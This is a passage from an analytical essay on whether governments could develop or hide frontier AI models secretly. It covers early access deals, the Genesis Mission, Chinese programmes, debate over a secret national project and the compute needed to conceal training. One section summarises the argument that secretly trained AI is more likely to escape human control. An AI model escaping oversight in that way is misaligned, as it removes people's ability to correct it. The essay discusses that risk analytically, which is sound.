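Deterrence is harder to combine with secrecy, since a rival can't fear a capability it knows nothing about. A state that wants to deter would do better to let others know roughly what it has and hide the details. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its neighbours believe it does. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. Both conditions could hold for a general AI model, because its owner can copy it easily and no simple countermeasure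 exists.

The United States has used both secrecy and disclosure for similar technology. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among its cases. The F-117 was in service for five years before the Air Force admitted in November 1988 that it existed. That month the Air Force also showed the B-2 to the press, eight months before its first flight.

A government can also use a secret AI model without revealing it. When an agency uses a model on its own computers to write code or analyse satellite pictures, it leaves no traces on anyone else's. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the model's stealth is high, so its owner should use it constantly and quietly. The logic of EternalBlue applies better to what a model produces, such as a list of flaws in a rival's power grid. A government might save the list for years while using the model every day.

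Rivalry also discourages waiting. OpenAI matched Claude Mythos's hacking skills within weeks, and a state that expects to lose its lead that quickly has reason to use it now. Publicly funded projects also face pressure to show results. The executive order behind the Genesis Mission, the US government's main programme for AI in science, required a demonstration within months, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

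Governments that rely on private developers have even less control. The developers need revenue to pay for their chips, so they will want to sell a version of whatever they build. Their staff can also object to secret work. Thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract.

### What governments had in late 2026

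The best-documented way governments get AI the public lacks is through early or special access to companies' models. American and British officials test some models before the public can use them, as Britain did with Claude Mythos Preview. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. These models refuse fewer requests involving classified material.

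As long as agencies depend on these models, their general lead over the public can't be much longer than the companies' own. An agency that got Claude Mythos on the first day of wide internal use would have had it 105 days before the public got Fable 5, and its lead in hacking would have lasted longer. The agency could add to its lead by training the model on secret data, though this would probably help most with specialised tasks.

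Governments can also restrict what companies sell. Xataka complains that developers themselves decide who may use their best models, by criteria that outsiders can't check. The export-control order of June 2026 was an exception, because it made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after their release. For almost three weeks, outsiders had less access than before, which the simple model of release delay doesn't allow for. The order is evidence that Washington could take a model away from the public, but it is conjecture that officials kept using the models themselves or had something better.

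In October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not work as an AI research laboratory. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. They had 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult consumers and religious organisations, which a secret development project would be unlikely to do, although the force could still recommend such a project.

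The Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, connects the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies to carry out research. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals in its first year, and that partners contributed computing and technology worth $2.5 billion. Anthropic alone has committed about 360 times as much, nearly all for computing, though over many years. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that this depends on private companies' large AI computers.

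Most of this happens in public. The Department of Energy advertises its latest grants in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has also had to answer reports, which he disputes, that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, will work on classified AI and advanced models. This is the clearest evidence of a hidden US government programme, but it doesn't show that the agency has a model as good as AI companies' best models.

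China publishes much less about its military programmes, but its civilian policy is to spread AI widely. In August 2025 its government set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027. DeepSeek and other companies give away powerful models. But there are signs of tighter control, such as news reports in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely.

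Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. Buying on that scale shows serious interest, but the notices describe many separate purchases, and China would presumably not publish notices for a secret project. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama 2, by then an old model, for military intelligence. Those researchers, at least, apparently had nothing much better to work with. A Chinese government model ahead of the American companies' models would be surprising given China's shortage of advanced chips, but none of this evidence rules one out.

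### The argument over a secret national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. The commission did not ask for secrecy. The priority rating would make secrecy difficult, because suppliers would have to fill the programme's orders first and other customers waiting for chips would soon ask about the delay.

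Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued for much tighter security that June in *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that AI companies protected their methods so badly that China could steal them and erase any American lead, and he expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. Companies have since lost secrets through hacking and departing staff. But the NSA, which had far more experience of keeping secrets, also lost its hacking tools. One contractor allegedly took home almost the entire library, though the *Post* reported that nobody had established how the Shadow Brokers got their copy. A government project might be more secure than a company, but the theft of a finished model could be worse than the theft of EternalBlue, because no patch would stop the stolen model from working.

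In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object that China would act against the project. A rival that expected it to give America permanent dominance, or to produce an AI that nobody could control, would have good reason to sabotage it, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. They compare this situation to nuclear deterrence and call it mutual assured AI malfunction. They think the threat of sabotage could discourage every major power from trying to dominate the others.

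Their objection is strongest against a project that rivals can see. If a project stayed hidden until it succeeded, nobody could sabotage it in time. Deterrence would also be dangerous if rivals couldn't tell whether a large data centre was training a decisive weapon or answering customers' questions, because bombing the wrong one could start a war. If this argument is right, even a government that wants to win has a reason to let rivals see enough of its project to avoid a mistaken attack.

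Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, objects to secrecy itself. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argues that secrecy makes the AI more likely to escape human control, because only a small group of specialists, working in a hurry and without outside criticism, could look for signs of it. He also warns that the few people in charge would gain enormous power before anyone else could object. His argument applies to companies as well as governments, and overlaps with Apollo Research's worries about internal deployment.

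EternalBlue gives Kokotajlo's first point some support, because a few officials judged a risk on behalf of hospitals that didn't know it existed. He mostly wants developers to reveal what their systems can do and why they believe them to be safe. A project could publish that while keeping the trained model and the method secret, which partly answers the usual objection that outside scrutiny would help China catch up. Some evidence of safety would reveal part of the method, as the cuts to METR's report on Anthropic suggest, so scrutiny and secrecy do conflict, though less than defenders of complete secrecy tend to assume.

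### Could anyone hide the computers?

Training a large model takes many chips, and the number depends on how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips needed = total calculations/(speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × time).

The table assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, but achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice, and that it uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Newer chips would need somewhat less power for the same work.

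| Total calculations | Finished in 100 days | Finished in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 chips, 4 megawatts | 800 chips, 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁶, the threshold in California's SB 53 | 29,000 chips, 41 megawatts | 7,900 chips, 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 chips, 405 megawatts | 79,000 chips, 111 megawatts |

A site that draws 405 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 340,000 American homes. It needs new power lines and rows of cooling equipment that anyone can count in satellite pictures. Epoch AI uses such pictures and building permits to track the largest AI data centres. A government could avoid the permits, but the heat and construction would be much harder to hide. An 11-megawatt site, however, could pass for an ordinary data centre.

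Training more slowly therefore makes a project easier to hide, but the model is finished later. If the best models improve by 15 ECI points a year, a model trained over a year instead of 100 days will be almost 11 points further behind the companies' best models when it is finished, unless the secret project has a better method.

Governments also have large computers that they don't need to hide. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AI-capable chips, uses around 30 megawatts and does classified work on nuclear weapons. At the efficiency assumed in the table, it could complete 10²⁶ calculations in a little over two months. Outsiders would notice no change in construction, chip orders or electricity use. But a run of 10²⁷ calculations would occupy the whole machine for nearly two years, and weapons scientists would want to use it during that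 time.

Similarly, *Wired* had reported the location, cost (about $2 billion) and power demand (65 megawatts) of the NSA's data centre in Utah by 2012, before it opened, but what the computers do there is still secret.

Chips are hard to track once they leave the factory. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could complete 10²⁶ calculations in about three weeks, but they were probably scattered among many buyers. The wide range shows how badly outsiders can miscount chips, even those that American officials were trying to track.

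A government could avoid construction and smuggling by taking over part of a company's data centre. Satellites would show the same buildings and the utility would supply the same power. The company's customers might notice slower service or a delayed model, but these would have many possible innocent explanations. The absence of visible new infrastructure is therefore good evidence against a secret project much larger than any public one, but poor evidence against one that uses existing machines.

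The researchers in a secret government AI project might be easier to overlook than its computers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A similar halt in publishing would be much harder to notice today, because the leading AI companies already publish little about their methods.
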